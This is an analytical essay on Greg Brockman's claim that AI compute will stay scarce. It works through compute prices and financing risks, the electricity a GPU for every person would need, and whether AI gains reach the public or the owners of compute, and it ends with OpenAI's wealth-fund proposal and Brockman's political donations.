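People have an unlimited number of problems, but there is a limit to what they will pay to solve them. If you would pay $5 to have an agent sort out your expenses and it costs $8, you'll do it yourself, and the agent won't use any compute. A high enough price ends any shortage, so Brockman's claim that compute will stay scarce depends on the price he has in mind, which he hasn't given. He told the June audience that prices would keep falling in the long term and that the most capable models would always cost the most.

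OpenAI's internal shortage is weak evidence, for the same reason. Its teams presumably don't pay for compute as a customer would, so they may run short because they ask for more than they would buy at the market price.

The prices companies pay for compute are better evidence, and for now they support Brockman. In *Dylan Patel*, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) that AI compute usually costs $10 to $15 million a year per megawatt of power it draws. That price has started to rise, and SpaceX has sold some compute at a rate of $25 to $40 million. In an earlier conversation, Dylan Patel argued that an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, was worth more than it had been three years before, although hardware normally loses value as it ages.

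New supply also takes years. Chip factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML, which needs mirrors from Carl Zeiss, and Dylan Patel doubts that such suppliers will get the money to expand much faster before 2029. A shortage at today's prices could therefore last several years. Brockman gives no end date for the shortage, which is harder to defend because high prices eventually pay for new factories.

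### Buying compute years ahead

Brockman told Sequoia's audience that OpenAI has a very simple business. It buys, rents and builds compute, then resells it "at a margin." He said that as long as the margin is positive, you want to do more of it.

The margin can be large. Dylan Patel says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt. If it rents that megawatt for $13 million, it has $37 million left for research and everything else. Most of that margin comes from having a better model, since anyone can rent the same servers and sell access to a free Chinese model such as Kimi for a small profit.

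But a lab with a positive margin today may not keep it for the life of its contract. Dylan Patel says OpenAI used to lose money on every answer from GPT-4. If competition cut a lab's annual revenue to $10 million per megawatt while its rent stayed at $13 million, it would lose $3 million a year on each megawatt until the contract ended. A lab can correctly predict that demand will grow and still buy too much compute, especially if its rivals are buying for the same customers.

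In February 2026, OpenAI cut its planned spending through 2030 to $600 billion, less than half its earlier forecast, according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*. Demand had not necessarily fallen, since Brockman said two months later that he was still looking for compute. But investors have to finance the construction, and they may lose patience while customers still have problems they want compute to solve.

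Much of the money is borrowed. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread. It also said share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

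A 2025 letter of intent between OpenAI and Nvidia shows how such financing can be circular. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems (OpenAI, 2025). If customers then bought less AI than expected, Nvidia could lose sales while its investment also lost value.

Overbuilding would hurt lenders and shareholders but make compute cheap for everyone else. Similarly, after the dot-com boom, people kept using fiber-optic cables long after the companies that laid them had gone bankrupt. Chips become obsolete much faster than cables, so users would benefit for less time.

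### One GPU per person

TechRadar's *You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU* quotes Brockman in its title. He made the remark in September 2025, when he also said the world would eventually need 10 billion GPUs. In April, Kim asked him about 8 billion, roughly one for each person alive. Brockman called one each "a good baseline" but said the industry was nowhere near building that many, and spoke instead of 10 million, 50 million or perhaps a bit more.

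Here is what those numbers imply if each GPU draws 1 kilowatt all year:

| GPUs | People per GPU | Power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 800 | 10 gigawatts | 88 terawatt-hours |
| 50 million | 160 | 50 gigawatts | 438 terawatt-hours |
| 8 billion | 1 | 8,000 gigawatts (8 terawatts) | about 70,000 terawatt-hours |

All the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026). One GPU per person would use about 145 times as much, which is more than twice all the electricity the world generates. TechRadar's warning of "petawatt" demand is still about a hundred times too high, since 10 billion GPUs at 1 kilowatt each would draw 10 terawatts. One kilowatt is probably too low, though, once you include cooling and networking. OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia covered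 "millions of GPUs", and if that meant 5 million, each would account for 2 kilowatts.

People don't need a whole GPU all day, though. With one for every 160 people, each person could have it to themselves for nine minutes a day, and data centers get much more use out of each chip by running many people's requests on it at once.

Chips also improve. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world's total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take five and a half years to go from the equivalent of 50 million of today's GPUs to 8 billion.

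That is probably too optimistic. The International Energy Agency expects data centers' electricity use only to double by 2030 (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, November 2026), so most of the growth would have to come from better chips. Still, each person could get the equivalent of one of today's GPUs without anyone building 8 billion of them.

### The case that everyone gains

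Brockman wants the benefits to spread widely. In September, while discussing cybersecurity, he told Stratechery that it was very important that a small number of labs not keep AI's new abilities to themselves forever, and that a "broad distribution of power" was part of OpenAI's mission. His general argument is similar. Anyone can use ChatGPT for free, prices fall over time, and developers and businesses can build on OpenAI's models. When OpenAI and Nvidia announced their agreement, he said the added scale would "empower every individual and business", Salian reported in *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce ‘the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History’*.

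OpenAI makes the case at greater length in *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper for G20 ministers that doesn't mention Brockman. The paper argues that people used to have to join an organization, hire one or raise money to get software, market research or design work done, but that agents could give them these things directly. A nurse or a mechanic could then turn what they know into a product without assembling a technical team. OpenAI says that at least 4 million Americans are running, starting or planning businesses with ChatGPT's help.

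The free version of ChatGPT supports Brockman's case. Someone who can't afford a specialist can ask it about their symptoms, and it doesn't matter to them that a hedge fund has a better model. If last year's best model can already make the diagnosis, falling prices will bring most of the benefit to nearly everyone.

It matters much more when people are competing. A trader gains by being faster than other traders, and a company in a lawsuit gains by having a better case than its opponent. In such contests, a cheap model that is a year behind may be worth very little. Dylan Patel says the trading firm Jane Street has an exclusive contract with OpenAI for an ultrafast version of GPT-5.6. If so, OpenAI already sells some of its best service to only one buyer.

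### The case that owners gain most

If compute is scarce and output depends on it, whoever owns compute or can outbid others for it should gain the most. Brockman told Kim that "we'll have to answer" which problems most deserve the largest data centers. He didn't say who "we" would be. If compute goes to the highest bidder, a treatment for a disease that mainly affects poor people could lose out to a slightly better advertising system. If OpenAI decides, one company will have a great deal of power over what gets done. OpenAI similarly warned in its paper for the G20 that if running AI is scarce or expensive, "society will ration intelligence".

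At the June conference, Brockman suggested, in Big Technology's paraphrase, that if the leading labs' models keep improving at about the same pace, the lab with the most compute will win. A company can win a market without taking most of the value it creates, but a single winner is hard to reconcile with a broad distribution of power unless that winner chooses to share.

Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take about 30% of the world's new AI compute in 2026 and 40 to 50% in 2027. They can pay more for each megawatt than other companies because they earn more from it. If this continues, he thinks they will control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. He bases the 2027 figure on signed deals, but for 2028 he assumes that prices, lenders and regulators won't stop the two companies.

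He also gives the best argument on the other side, which is that users have so far kept most of the value. Jane Street, for example, makes far more from Anthropic's models than Anthropic makes from Jane Street. But he doubts this will last, and calls his own hope that it will "my cope". If a lab's researchers can get more out of a megawatt than its customers can, the lab has a reason to keep that power for itself. The public could then get a shrinking share of compute even as the total grows.

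OpenAI's own data suggest that the gap in AI use among its customers is widening. In January 2026, companies in the top tenth by AI use generated 2.6 times as much AI output per active user as companies in the middle, and by June they generated 8.3 times as much. More output isn't necessarily more useful work. But OpenAI attributes the gap partly to better training and tools, so free access to ChatGPT won't close it.

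For workers, the labor share, the part of national income that goes to employees rather than owners of capital, matters most. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

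A falling labor share doesn't have to make workers poorer. Suppose workers get 50% of a national income of $100, or $50, and national income then grows to $110. If their share falls to 48%, they get $52.80 and are better off. If it falls to 45%, they get $49.50 and are worse off.

We can't tell from the 2026 figure how much AI is to blame, since the US labor share began falling long before ChatGPT. Gross income also includes the money companies set aside to replace worn-out equipment. Chips wear out quickly, so a data-center boom can push the labor share down before anyone loses a job to an AI agent. Still, a falling labor share is what the critics would expect. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that as machines create more of the value, wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots", and that the answer is to give more people a share in the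 machines.

### OpenAI's plan to share the gains

OpenAI proposed something similar in April 2026. Its 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", suggests a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to every citizen. AI companies would provide some of the initial money, according to Fortune (2026), though The Decoder notes that the paper leaves the financing details open. OpenAI also suggests shifting taxes away from labor by raising taxes on corporate income, on top earners' capital gains and possibly on automated labor.

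The fund would have to be enormous to make much difference. At a 4% return, paying $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would take $8.5 trillion, ten times what investors thought OpenAI was worth in March. A smaller fund could grow over time, and the taxes could raise money sooner.

The think tank Searchlight found a solid foundation of redistributive ideas in the paper. But Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to limiting extra help to workers in particular industries, because an earlier US program for people who lost jobs to trade had similar limits and proved inadequate. Others doubted that OpenAI was sincere. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He thought OpenAI could do better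 by using the industry's lobbying money to support such policies.

OpenAI's global affairs team wrote the paper, so it is evidence of the company's position and not necessarily of Brockman's.

### Leading the Future

Critics also pointed out that Brockman's own money was going to Leading the Future, a fund he helped launch. It backs candidates who favor lighter AI regulation and supports a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Quartz quotes Jeremy Slevin, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, who responded to OpenAI's paper by complaining about the "hundreds of millions of dollars" being spent to defeat politicians with similar ideas.

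The sums are smaller than that. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that groups on both sides of the AI debate spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. Federal filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* show that Brockman and his wife, Anna, had each given Leading the Future $12.5 million by the end of March 2026. Goldman's article calls Brockman the biggest donor, but he was only one of the major ones, since the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million.

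Fortune (2026) later reported that the couple had given $50 million. That figure probably includes the second $25 million, which Brockman has since backed out of giving. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the group's cash fell from $51.1 million in March to $31.5 million at the end of June, after it moved $20 million to affiliated groups. There is no sign that another $25 million came in during those months.

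Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores conflicts most clearly with OpenAI's paper, which favors auditing AI systems and reporting incidents. Bores, a New York politician, wrote the state's AI safety and transparency law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in a congressional primary, and a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which has clashed with OpenAI over regulation, told Goldman he hoped the paper meant an end to attacks on politicians who push the policies OpenAI now endorses.

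This criticism is fair on safety but weaker on sharing the wealth, because Bores's law wasn't about wealth funds or capital gains taxes. The group also didn't end up with much influence over the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, and the biggest bet by Leading the Future's affiliates, on a Senate seat in South Carolina, lost.

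Brockman says his political donations, which also include money for a group that supports President Trump, serve OpenAI's broader mission. "Getting that right and making that benefit everyone, that's the most important thing," he told WIRED, as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says the Brockmans support Leading the Future personally, and that the company neither directs the group nor gives money to any super PAC. This answers the charge that OpenAI funds the group, but not why OpenAI's president would pay to defeat someone whose safety law resembles what the company recommends.

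In his interviews with Kim and Stratechery, Brockman didn't say whether he supports a wealth fund or higher taxes on capital. Since he put none of his own money into OpenAI, nearly all of his stake would count as a capital gain. If he sold it for about $25 billion, each extra percentage point of capital gains tax would cost him roughly $250 million, ten times what he and his wife gave Leading the Future.
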